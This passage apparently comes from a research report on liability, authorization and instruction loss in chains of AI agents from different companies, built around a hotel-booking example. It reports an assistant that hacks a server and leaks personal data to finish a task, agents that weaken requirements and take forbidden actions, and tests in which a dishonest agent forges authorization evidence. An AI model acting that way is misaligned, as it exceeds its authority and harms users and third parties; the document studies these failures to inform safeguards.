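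This reply works less well when harm comes from the way two agents interact. Suppose the hotel's terms let its agent release any unconfirmed room at 6 p.m., and the wholesaler has promised only to send confirmations by 8 p.m. The hotel's agent could release the rooms before the confirmations arrive, even though the hotel and the wholesaler have both kept their promises. A still owes Ana her €10,000, but it may have nobody to claim from. A could avoid this by requiring B to guarantee the rooms themselves, if B is willing to sell it that guarantee.

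California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Srinivasan, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. She objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which company cannot use this defence. The wording she quotes seems to rule it out for all three. Dividing the loss among them is harder, since each company can presumably still argue that another's agent was at fault.

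### People outside the contracts

Contracts give much less protection to people who never signed one. A working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority discussed such a case in a May 2026 paper, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. A user tells her assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight, but the server that holds her data is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Those people have no agreement with the user, the company that deployed the assistant or the company that built its model. The paper is a discussion document and creates no new legal duties.

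The victims could sue for negligence. According to Keith (2026) in *Panel*, they would generally have to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The Business Times article explains that this is difficult because the company that built the model may never have heard of the company whose server the assistant attacked, and an ordinary consumer can't get the logs and code needed to work out what went wrong.

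An alternative is to make certain companies pay whether or not they were at fault. The same article objects that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would be just as liable as one that didn't, so it would have no incentive to test. This objection would also apply to a firebreak under which one company accepts all the liability. But a company that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for. If testing reduces the yearly chance of a €10,000 loss from 10% to 2%, the expected cost falls from €1,000 to €200, so any test that costs less than €800 a year is worth doing. The objection is more convincing if the company can't reduce the risk, or would go bankrupt before paying.

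Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff and a verifiable identity for each agent. She also wants legislators to decide how companies share liability, and suggests three possible rules, which can have very different results for a victim. Suppose a stranger loses €10,000, a court finds A 20% at fault, B 30% and C 50%, and C is bankrupt. If each company pays only in proportion to its fault, the victim gets €2,000 from A and €3,000 from B, and loses the other €5,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full €10,000 from A or B, and those two have to cover C's share. The GDPR already has such a rule for personal data. Under Article 82(4), each controller or processor responsible for damage from the same processing is liable to the victim for all of it.

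Srinivasan's other option is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This would give strangers some of the advantage that Ana gets from her contract, since they would know which company to pursue first. That company might not be the one a contract would identify, though. Ana's contract is with the agency, but the orchestrator in her booking is her own assistant, so the presumption would apply to the company that built the assistant.

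The US AI Agent Accountability Act would also place liability on an agent's developer or operator. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and it was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it that November. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The bill might therefore help the victims in the Singapore example, but it would do nothing about Ana's lost rooms. It also doesn't appear to make a company liable for hacking by an outside agent merely because the company's own agent engaged it.

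Another proposal would make it easier to find out whose agent caused the harm. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in September 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for finding AI agents on an organisation's network and verifying who built them. This is close to the identity standard that Srinivasan wants. But many companies may deploy agents from the same developer, so a hotel that traced a bad request only to the developer would still not know which company to claim from.

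## Does authority survive a change of owner?

A contract can settle who pays after a hotel's agent ignores Ana's limits, but to prevent the mistake, the hotel has to know that she authorised the booking, what she allowed, and whether she has since changed her mind. On its way to the hotel, her request twice passes to an agent with a different owner. Current standards let each company identify who contacted it, but they are much worse at conveying Ana's permission beyond that contact.

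### What each company learns through A2A

Suppose both crossings use A2A. According to *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guide to the protocol, A2A messages don't directly carry the identity of the user or the calling software. Instead, the caller identifies itself in the headers of its web request, usually with an access token. An earlier guide, A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, says this identity may be the end user's, the client application's or both, and leaves the receiving server to decide what the caller may do. The agency might therefore learn that it is dealing with Ana, with her assistant's software, or with both, depending on which credential the search sub-agent presents.

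The hotel learns less. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) points out that each onward request in A2A is a new one, with the intermediary as its direct caller, so the hotel can verify that the agency sent the request. The agency will probably include Ana's name, since the hotel needs one for the reservation, but this doesn't prove that she authorized the request, because anyone can put a name in a message.

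| | Agency's agent | Hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct caller | Ana, her software or both | The agency |
| Ana's identity | Verified if the credential identifies her | Whatever the agency passes on |
| Ana's limits | Whatever the search sub-agent writes | Whatever the agency writes |
| Earlier agents | Assistant not shown | Assistant and search sub-agent not shown |
| Caller's memory, tools and instructions | Hidden | Hidden |

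A caller can learn somewhat more about the agent it hires from that agent's card, which also lists the credentials the agent requires. But the agent's operator writes the card. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, notes that no third party vouches for what a card claims, even if a signature shows who published it. The agency can check that the card is the hotel's, but not that the hotel's agent will respect Ana's cancellation terms.

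The designers of A2A hid the rest so that companies can cooperate without exposing their systems. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the standard doesn't describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. If the hotel's agent gets a payment company to take the deposit, A2A doesn't require the hotel's agent to tell the agency or Ana.

Under A2A, an agent that needs Ana's permission can pause its task and mark it as waiting for authorization. If the agent that hired it is working for someone else, that agent can pause its own task too, so the request passes back up the chain until it reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that builds identity tools for agents, quotes the current draft of the specification, which does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. The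 companies therefore have to agree separately on what Ana's approval of the hotel covers. The draft also says that agents may not treat the pause itself as permission, or assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages.

### Whether A2A assumes a single principal

Qian and colleagues call A2A "single-principal by design" because one orchestrator assigns the work and resolves any ambiguity. They say the protocol doesn't provide for two independent orchestrators meeting as peers, and that letting the orchestrators talk to each other would only move the problem up a level, because nobody has authority over both.

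The project's front page, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, says instead that A2A is for agents built by different companies and running on separate servers. The design fits that description. If one principal owned and trusted every agent, there would be little reason to hide each agent's tools from the others, or to let the receiving server decide what a caller may do. The hotel's agent can also pause a task until somebody authorises it, so the caller does not resolve everything.

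But Qian and colleagues are right that A2A doesn't represent a second principal. Its messages have no standard way to show that the agency's agent acts for both Ana and the agency. A2A allows several principals but leaves their relationship to be defined elsewhere. A protocol that assumed a single principal would be unsuitable for Ana's booking, but A2A can work if contracts and tokens define that relationship.

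MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose, requires every operation and every decision about a conflict to be attributable to a particular principal. An agent must also identify itself before it can send anything else. MPAC leaves issuing identities and managing cryptographic keys to other systems, so the hotel would learn which principal an agent claims to act for but would need another system to prove it.

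### A token that lists the earlier agents

That proof would most likely come from OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app access to her calendar without giving it her password. An *authorization server* issues the app an access token, which the calendar service checks before granting access. Otsuka and colleagues observe that OAuth assumes the person is present to consent and that access passes only once, from her to one application. But agents often act hours after the person has left, and they pass work on to other agents.

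An extension called token exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets an agent trade one token for another. The new token can take two forms. Under *impersonation*, it identifies only Ana, so a service can't distinguish the agent from her. Under *delegation*, it identifies Ana and also the agent that is acting for her. If each exchange also keeps the agents named before, the token that the agency's agent holds after two handoffs might look like this, with its dates and signature left out:

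```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "reserve_room",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "search-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub", for subject, is the person the agents are acting for. The outermost "act", for actor, is the agent acting now, and each "act" nested inside it is an earlier agent. Anyone who reads the token can count three agents and therefore two handoffs.

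They can't use that count to decide whether to allow a request, though, because RFC 8693 makes the earlier actors informational only. A service that applies the standard considers only Ana, the other top-level contents of the token and the current actor. It could keep the full list for an investigation, but it couldn't refuse a booking because the assistant is on the list or because the list is too long. The authorization server would have to apply any limit on depth when it issues the token.

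The list also omits what each agent was allowed to do, which *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a weakness. Another weakness is that the authorization server writes the list alone, without any proof from the agents that they delegated anything. If Ana's assistant limited the search sub-agent to €300 and the agency later claimed the limit was €400, the names in the token would not show who was right.

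### Drafts for carrying a permission between companies

An authorization server is usually responsible for one organisation's services, and a hotel has no particular reason to accept a token issued by the company behind Ana's assistant. A draft on identity chaining, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes how to get a permission from one organisation's server to another's. Applied to Ana's first crossing, it would work as follows:

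1. The search sub-agent asks its own authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the agency's server.
2. It gives the grant to the agency's agent.
3. The agency's agent presents the grant to the agency's server, which checks the signature.
4. The agency's server issues a token of its own, for use on the agency's systems.

The agency would repeat the steps with the hotel. Each time, the receiving server has to trust the one that signed the grant. A wholesaler and a hotel group that do business every day can arrange this in advance. Otsuka and colleagues warn that the receiving service often has no prior basis for such trust, which seems likely if Ana's software has only just found the agency. The identity-chaining draft also does not define how to represent the details that a server copies, changes or removes, so Ana's €400 limit could arrive in a form that the agency's server can't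 process.

The draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues would add a record for each handoff. The record names the agent that delegated, the agent that received the task and the time, and it can include the permission and a readable summary. The authorization server must sign the record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too, so that neither the server nor that agent can invent or deny a delegation alone. The draft also requires attenuation at every handoff.

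The draft treats a change of owner as more serious than an extra handoff. A server may enforce a maximum depth, but it should ask the user to approve a delegation to another trust domain, meaning another organisation's authorization server, unless an existing agreement already covers that kind of delegation. The approval screen must state whether the delegation crosses into another domain. If an agency and a hotel used different servers, the user would be asked to approve the delegation between them. Ben's tour operator could run all four of its agents on one server and never ask him.

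Comparing permissions is harder than the rule suggests. In the draft's example, agent A lets B carry out operations on a shopping cart, and B lets C check the stock of one item. C's permission seems narrower, but the code for B's allows only an action called "cart_op", and the code for C's allows only one called "inventory_check". A server that compared the two literally would find that B had passed on a permission it never had. The example may be only a sketch, but Otsuka and colleagues say services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from one handoff to the next, and two companies are less likely to share one than two departments are.

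None of this is a finished standard. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, published the first version of their draft in June 2026, and it expires on 8 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. It covers only linear chains and leaves cases where two branches meet at the same agent to later work. Identity chaining was still a draft when they cited it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a draft from July 2026, applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found only a "TODO" in the security analysis section of an earlier version.

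### An experiment with a four-party reimbursement claim

Donno and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested whether the last agent in an A2A chain can check both who is contacting it and what an earlier party authorized. Their test scenario was an invented medical reimbursement with four parties. A client starts the claim, a patient's agent writes the authorization, a hospital's agent validates the claim, and an insurer's agent decides on it. The authorization sets the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. The chain has three handoffs if the client is itself an agent, or two if it is a program that a person uses.

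The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each of which kept the protections of the one before it.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, plain A2A | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
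| C3 | A signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The evidence in C2 includes a *hash* of the authorization, a short fingerprint that stops matching if somebody changes the amount or the beneficiary. It also contains the expected path, an expiry time and a number that works only once. A secret key protects the evidence, and every component that creates or checks evidence has that key. In C3, each party signs with its own key.

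All four configurations completed the honest claim in 100 runs each. The researchers then tried 15 kinds of interference, including posing as another sender, altering the request or the authorization, adding an unexpected party, and reusing old messages or expired evidence. The checks rejected 14 of them. For five of the attacks, they repeated the test 100 times, and the software rejected every attempt. They caution that these repetitions show that the code behaves consistently, not how often it would catch attacks in general.

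The successful attempt gave the hospital permission to approve reimbursements, which the patient's agent had never granted. The software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order, but it didn't compare one party's permissions with the next party's. A valid path therefore doesn't establish attenuation, which requires that Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is what one agent may do and Sᵢ₊₁ is what the next may do. Attenuation has to be checked separately. The researchers tested the path check in isolation, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have got a false claim through the whole system.

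In a separate test, which is more worrying for chains across owners, the hospital's agent was dishonest. It raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and used the shared key to produce new evidence for the higher amount. The insurer's agent accepted it, even with every protection in C3 switched on. The shared key can prove only that someone with the key produced the evidence, and the hospital has the key. Inside one company, this might be acceptable, because the same owner answers for everyone with the key. But when a patient, a hospital and an insurer have different interests, the insurer has to rely on the honesty of a party whose claim it is supposed to check.

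Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the first party's signature all the way down the chain, having each party sign its own handoff, or using credentials that an intermediary can narrow but not broaden. The draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues recommends signatures of the second kind. All three options need more work on keys and policies, which this experiment left out; its software didn't have to issue, replace or revoke keys.

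The five milliseconds of extra processing seems small compared with the time a language model usually takes to answer, though the measurement excludes the network. The larger limitation is that the researchers controlled all four parties and gave them a fixed path that they knew in advance. They did not test agents that find each other while working, identical requests that arrive at the same moment, or servers that restart. They also did not vary the length of the chain or compare it with a version under one owner. The experiment therefore shows how a particular design can fail, but not how much worse the problem gets with each handoff or change of owner.

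Other designs have different gaps. Donno and colleagues compare theirs with six, including the work of South and colleagues (2025) on authenticated delegation, which models how a person can give an agent authority that others can verify and audit. They judge that it establishes where the authority came from but only partly handles several handoffs. Two designs in the comparison handle several handoffs and also enforce narrowing, but one has only a specification for working with A2A and the other has an experimental adapter. None of the seven combines all of these features with a completed test on A2A.

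### How a withdrawn permission reaches the last agent

Ana might change her mind while the agency is still negotiating. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes three times when a system can check that a permission is still valid, each with a drawback. If it checks only at the start, the hotel could charge Ana after she has cancelled. If it checks every time an agent uses the permission, it can stop the charge but might leave her with flights and no room. If it checks just before delivering the result, the hotel may have already reserved the room. Tallam regards this as a choice about governance as much as engineering. The agency and the hotel may choose differently, and Ana may not know what either chose.

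When someone withdraws an agent's authority, many systems simply wait for its token to expire. Tallam cites work by Parakhin showing why this works badly for agents. The number of actions an agent can still take grows with its speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes two requests a second with a ten-minute token could make 1,200 requests before the token expires. A token limited to ten uses would allow at most ten, however fast the agent worked. Parakhin estimates that limits based on use cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

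Each crossing can add to the delay before a withdrawal of permission takes full effect. Under identity chaining, the agency's server and the hotel's server each issue a token, and cancelling Ana's original token does not by itself cancel those. Suppose each server's tokens last for a time T, regardless of when the previous token expires. If Ana withdraws her permission just after the agency gets its token, the agency can still exchange that token for one at the hotel shortly before it expires, and the hotel's token then lasts for another T. After k crossings, the permission could survive for almost kT, or almost 20 minutes for two crossings with ten-minute tokens. If no token could outlast the one it came from, the delay would never exceed T.

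Notifying every service of a withdrawal would be quicker. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, in which an authorization server sends a notice as soon as it withdraws a token, but only to services that have subscribed. Ben's tour operator can subscribe all of its own systems when it installs them. The hotel would have to subscribe to the agency's server or to Ana's, and Ana's server may have no record of the hotel. A withdrawal also can't undo what an agent has already done. If the room is already booked, Ana needs a cancellation, which depends on the terms the agency obtained.

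### Matching the records of several companies

If the hotel charges Ana anyway, someone has to establish whether her withdrawal reached the agency, whether the agency passed it on, and whether the charge came before or after. Both companies' logs may be accurate, but the agency's might list its own booking number and the name of Ana's software, while the hotel's lists a different reservation number and the agency's name. Otsuka and colleagues say no standard ensures that the logs of three organisations in a chain agree, refer to one another, or even use compatible formats. They also say no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically, at the third or fourth handoff, which person authorised a particular agent to take a particular action.

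The draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues could help, since it recommends passing along a reference number for the user's original consent, which investigators could search for in each company's log. But the draft leaves the lookup method to each system, so the hotel might hold a reference to Ana's consent without being able to read the consent itself. The number also weakens privacy, because the companies could use it to connect the three logs, just as an auditor could. Otsuka and colleagues say no current framework provides both useful investigations and real protection against this kind of linking.

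Many companies keep poor records even of their own agents. In a 2026 survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents. In 45.6%, agents used shared keys, which can make it impossible to tell which agent did something. The survey was by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, finds few documented deployments where a person can reliably trace an agent's actions, keep them within what she delegated and contest them afterwards.

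### Failures that need neither a long chain nor a second owner

Tallam reports three failures from a business AI platform in real use, none of which involved an attacker. In the first, the software failed to connect a user's session to the one shared workspace it was meant for, and fell back to the user's wider general access. In the second, the platform reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the restriction to that workspace had not taken effect. In the third, the platform could confirm the name of an add-on agent but not that its software was genuine. The engineers fixed the first two by making the platform refuse access whenever the restriction failed. Three cases from one platform can't show how common such faults are, but they show that controls on authority can fail before any task leaves the company.

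Tallam also discusses *aggregation*, where pieces of information that are each permitted together reveal something that nobody agreed to reveal. An airline's agent may know when Ana is away, and a delivery company's agent may know her address. An agent that combines the two learns when her home will be empty. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, because it is hard to predict which combinations a language model will make or what they will disclose. Depth and crossings would not reliably warn of this, since it can happen with a single agent that has two sources.

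### Separating the effects of depth from those of crossings

Two comparisons help separate the causes. In one, all the agents in the chain have the same owner, as in Ben's booking, and in the other, the chain has only one handoff.

| Failure | With one owner | With one handoff |
|---|---|---|
| The last agent can't verify the original user | Remains, but the owner can add a check | Mostly disappears |
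| The token omits the limits set at earlier handoffs | Remains, but the owner can look them up | Mostly disappears |
| An intermediary rewrites the permission with a shared key | Remains possible, but one owner answers for it | Disappears |
| Separately issued tokens outlive a withdrawal | Avoidable with one authorization server | Remains if the handoff is a crossing |
| Logs don't match | Easier to fix | Remains if the handoff is a crossing |
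| Nobody checks whether a permission has grown | Remains | Remains |
| Software falls back to wider access | Remains | Remains |
| Permitted data reveal something private when combined | Remains | Remains |

The depth of the chain causes the first two. As with reports on the work, the important step is from one handoff to two, because the last agent must then rely on what an intermediary passes on. A third or fourth handoff gives more agents a chance to lose or change the permission, but the same kind of signed record for each handoff could protect a chain of any length.

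Crossings between owners make these problems hard to repair and cause most of the trouble with withdrawals and logs. Each crossing may require another agreement about whose signatures to trust, what a permission means and who must be told when it ends. Ana can therefore use the number of crossings as a rough guide to how many such agreements her booking depends on, although two crossings between long-standing partners could be safer than one between strangers.

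Some of Ana's limits can survive a change of owner without any of these agreements. If she pays with a card number that her bank caps at €400, the bank will refuse a larger charge no matter how many companies have handled the number. But only the hotel can honour free cancellation, and it has to receive that condition before it can agree to it.

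## Do instructions change as they pass down the chain?

Ana's condition of free cancellation must pass through three handoffs before the hotel's agent can agree to it. In the simple model of independent losses used earlier, if each handoff has a 0.95 probability of preserving a condition, the condition survives three handoffs about 86% of the time and ten handoffs about 60% of the time.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a formal version of this. A single vote is biased towards the right answer by μ₀, and each step passes on a fraction γ of the bias it receives, so γᴸμ₀ remains after L steps. The proof assumes that no new evidence enters the chain, so a chain can do better if some of its agents look things up or check the work.

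### Why the steps may not be independent

Some limits are easier to pass on than others. A price of €400 is hard to misread, but each agent may reword "somewhere quiet, but not too far out". Suppose agents always keep the same half of Ana's limits and keep each of the others 90% of the time. On average, they keep 95% of her limits in the first handoff, and 67% remain after ten. If every limit had the same 95% chance of being kept at each handoff, only 60% would remain. Agents that run on the same model probably have trouble with the same limits, which would also make more limits last through a long chain than the average for one handoff suggests.

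*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an agent as more likely to adopt an error each time it hears it from another agent. In a simple chain, an agent hears from only one other agent. When the researchers planted an error in the first agent of such a chain, the error spread one agent at a time.

Two precautions change the figures much more.

| Assumption | 1 handoff | 3 handoffs | 10 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
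| Each handoff keeps a limit 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| Half the limits are safe, half survive 90% of the time | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| Every agent also forwards Ana's own words | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Somebody checks the offer against her request | 99% | 97% | 92% |

The third row assumes that the forwarded words arrive unchanged and that the hotel's agent acts on them 95% of the time, so the length of the chain doesn't matter. The fourth row assumes that Ana's assistant compares the offer with her request before anyone pays, and that it notices and corrects a missing limit 80% of the time. Ten handoffs with that check are nearly as safe as a single handoff without it.

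Forwarding more than the request can cause errors. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied sub-agents that inherit the whole conversation of the agent that created them. That conversation may contain a conclusion the first agent has since replaced, and a sub-agent that acts on it makes a mistake even when its context also contains the right answer. Some of the smaller models performed worse when they inherited everything. If Ana has moved her trip from 12 May to 19 May, the agency needs her current request, not the earlier drafts.

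### Chains that only repeat a message

In the simplest experiments, models pass on a text without using it. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one example, a lorry driver is fined after his load of slabs writes off a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story is about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation.

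The losses depended heavily on which languages and models the text passed through. With French as the other language, the share of claims that the original text supported fell slowly. When each round passed through four languages and more than one model, only about 5% of the claims were still accurate after ten rounds, or 50 translations. Stricter prompts and a lower *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, both reduced the loss. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

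These models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and agents don't delegate tasks such as hotel bookings by translating them into Thai. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested a more realistic handoff. Each message was a work brief with twelve invented facts, including deadlines and prohibitions. Six agents rewrote it in turn, each seeing only the previous version. Zeng compared five formats, including free prose and JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

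A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six rewrites in every format. It did best with ordinary prose and an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, keeping all the facts. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made little difference. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format.

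Zeng's results also show how the independence assumption can mislead. In the strong model's worst format, the model lost 2.7% of the facts when it first put the brief into that format and almost nothing afterwards. Under the independence assumption, the 97.3% that remained after six rewrites would imply that each rewrite kept 99.5%. For that model, a change of format would have been a much better predictor of loss than the number of handoffs. The small model kept losing facts in every format as the chain went on.

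A correct message survived well with the strong model, but a wrong one lasts just as well. In the chains of small models, Zeng replaced one person's name with another after the third rewrite. The wrong name was still there after the sixth rewrite in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. No agent could have corrected the name from the message alone, just as the hotel's agent could not correct a wrong arrival date using only the agency's message.

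### Chains that shorten or reinterpret it

Agents rarely copy a brief in full. They summarise it, add it to a plan and leave out what seems settled. Zeng cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. According to Zeng, the strong model's results differ because the stages in Ao's study transformed the content.

A limit can also stay in the message but be weakened so that the next agent no longer treats it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models office tasks with an unmet requirement. In one task, a document must not go to a supplier until it passes a security review. The first agent correctly notices that the approval is missing, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.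 The same could happen to Ana's request if "must have free cancellation" became "would prefer free cancellation".

The researchers tested several kinds of handoff and recorded how often the requirement was weakened and how often the last agent chose a forbidden action.

| Handoff | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Full requirement passed on | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25% | 0% |
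| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed over several steps | 100% | 83.3% |
| Compressed aggressively over several steps | 100% | 79.2% |

The effect of chain length alone is unknown, because the versions with more steps also used different wording and a different structure. In the tests with several steps, one model wrote the whole sequence in a single response, and a separate call then chose the action. These tests didn't use a chain of agents that each decided to delegate. Sun and colleagues also built the handoffs to put requirements under pressure, so the percentages don't estimate how often instructions change in ordinary use.

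They repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding back the full requirement: the instruction to stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. In a related test, the instruction to stop was enough by itself, but naming the missing approval without that instruction left the rate at 73.4%. Ana's assistant should therefore write "do not book without free cancellation", which says what to do if the condition fails, instead of only listing free cancellation among her wishes.

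Prompting the last agent to check its authorisation also cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the handoff was still damaged in about 95% of cases. An investigator who looked only at the outcome would think the message had arrived intact, and the next agent to rely on the message might not have the same prompt.

Limits can widen as well as weaken when agents pass them on. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told not to delete anything outside one folder, an instruction that then becomes "clean up irrelevant files". An agent that complies with anything its rules don't plainly forbid would have no reason to object to the new wording.

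*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of changing agents from that of shortening the message. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The designers' notes show that 300 characters were enough to explain the rules.

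All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the last agent did about as well as the single agent had after four. When Liu gave each new agent the complete record of the earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce learning. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. In the games where the loss was largest, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of it when the writer of each note could read the full record, even though the next agent still received only 300 characters.

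These agents passed on rules they had discovered, which is harder than passing on stated limits. All eight also had the same job, and none of them chose to delegate it. But the remedy also applies to bookings. The agency's agent should write its request to the hotel from Ana's original request, not from the search sub-agent's summary of her assistant's summary.

### What a single handoff can lose or recover

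*Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes several problems at the first handoff in systems where one model plans a search and another carries it out. If the second model fails to open a website and doesn't report the failure, the planner may have no sign that anything is missing. The planner also sometimes treated correct work as unreliable. Some planners added unsupported details to the queries they delegated, though the paper notes that models working alone do this too.

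Which model receives a task may matter more than whether the task is delegated. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested models on collections of documents that contained misleading material. A strong model made no more errors when it delegated the reading to a copy of itself than when it read the documents alone. With weaker sub-agents, errors rose as the gap in ability grew. In three of the collections, the strong model made no errors alone but between 8 and 14 in 20 when it delegated to a weaker sub-agent.

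This gives Ana a different reason to care about a change of owner. She or her supplier chooses the model behind the search sub-agent, but the hotel chooses the model behind its own agent, and she probably won't know which one it uses. The error rate could rise when instructions pass to a new owner simply because that owner bought a cheaper model.

Later agents can also undo some of the damage if they have the evidence. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) exposed the first agent in a chain to slanted comments about a political recall vote. The influence faded over three steps as later agents moved back towards what the evidence supported. With one set of comments, the shift fell from 0.066 to 0.058 to 0.047 on the paper's scale. The main set still had a detectable effect at the third step. The experiment covered only one topic in one language. The hotel's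 agent could correct a wrong room price this way because it has the price list, but it has no independent evidence of whether Ana wants to be able to cancel.

Research on teams of agents gives larger numbers but is less informative about chains. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding the tools, prompts and computing budget constant. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator that checked the work amplified them by a factor of 4.4. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On a financial task that divided neatly into parts, a coordinated team did 80.8% better.

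The figure of 17.2 isn't evidence about long chains, because the agents in those teams didn't hand work to one another. The coordinated teams did, but the study varied how each team was organised, not how many times a task was passed on. The study does support checking the result, as in the fourth row of the first table.

Splitting a job can even reduce errors. Anchan and Sen (2026) argue in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that a single agent gets worse as its context fills up, so once a job is long enough, the benefit of a fresh agent outweighs the drawbacks of a handoff. For a task of reconciling accounts, their model predicted that splitting the work would start to help at about ten steps, and splitting it did better than using a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. (They call the number of steps "depth", which is unrelated to delegation depth.) A rule that discouraged every handoff would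 sometimes make Ana's booking less reliable.

### Agents that serve different parties

The experiments above give every agent the same aim, so they don't show what happens when the next agent also works for somebody else. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on a related problem, in which one agent serves several people with different wishes and authority. Nobody in the study delegates to a second agent, so the delegation depth is zero.

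In the first task, the model receives requests from several colleagues and must follow the most senior colleague's when they conflict. Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted than when they agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3's from 94.2% to 91.2%. The conflict may not explain the whole drop, though, because when four models received the senior colleague's request alone, accuracy clearly rose for only two.

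Another task was to arrange a meeting for people with different calendars. The best model succeeded 80.1% of the time. The researchers reran the task on four models with the same calendars but a single organiser speaking for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 63.0% to 94.4% when participants gave their availability at the start. This suggests that keeping track of several principals is hard even without a long chain. But with a single organiser, the models also had fewer people to question, and success depended a good deal on which model played the participants.

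*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which assistants order from restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers, and each business has its own agent. An order is therefore a handoff to an agent with a different principal, much like the agency's agent booking with the hotel's. The agents can only search, send and read messages, propose orders and pay, so a business's agent cannot delegate to another agent.

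Customers' assistants strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying fast was 10 to 30 times as great an advantage as offering better quality. Ana could therefore get a poor room even if the hotel received all her limits, because her agent or the agency's stopped looking too soon. The experiment doesn't compare this market with one where a single company owns all the agents, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the change of principal.

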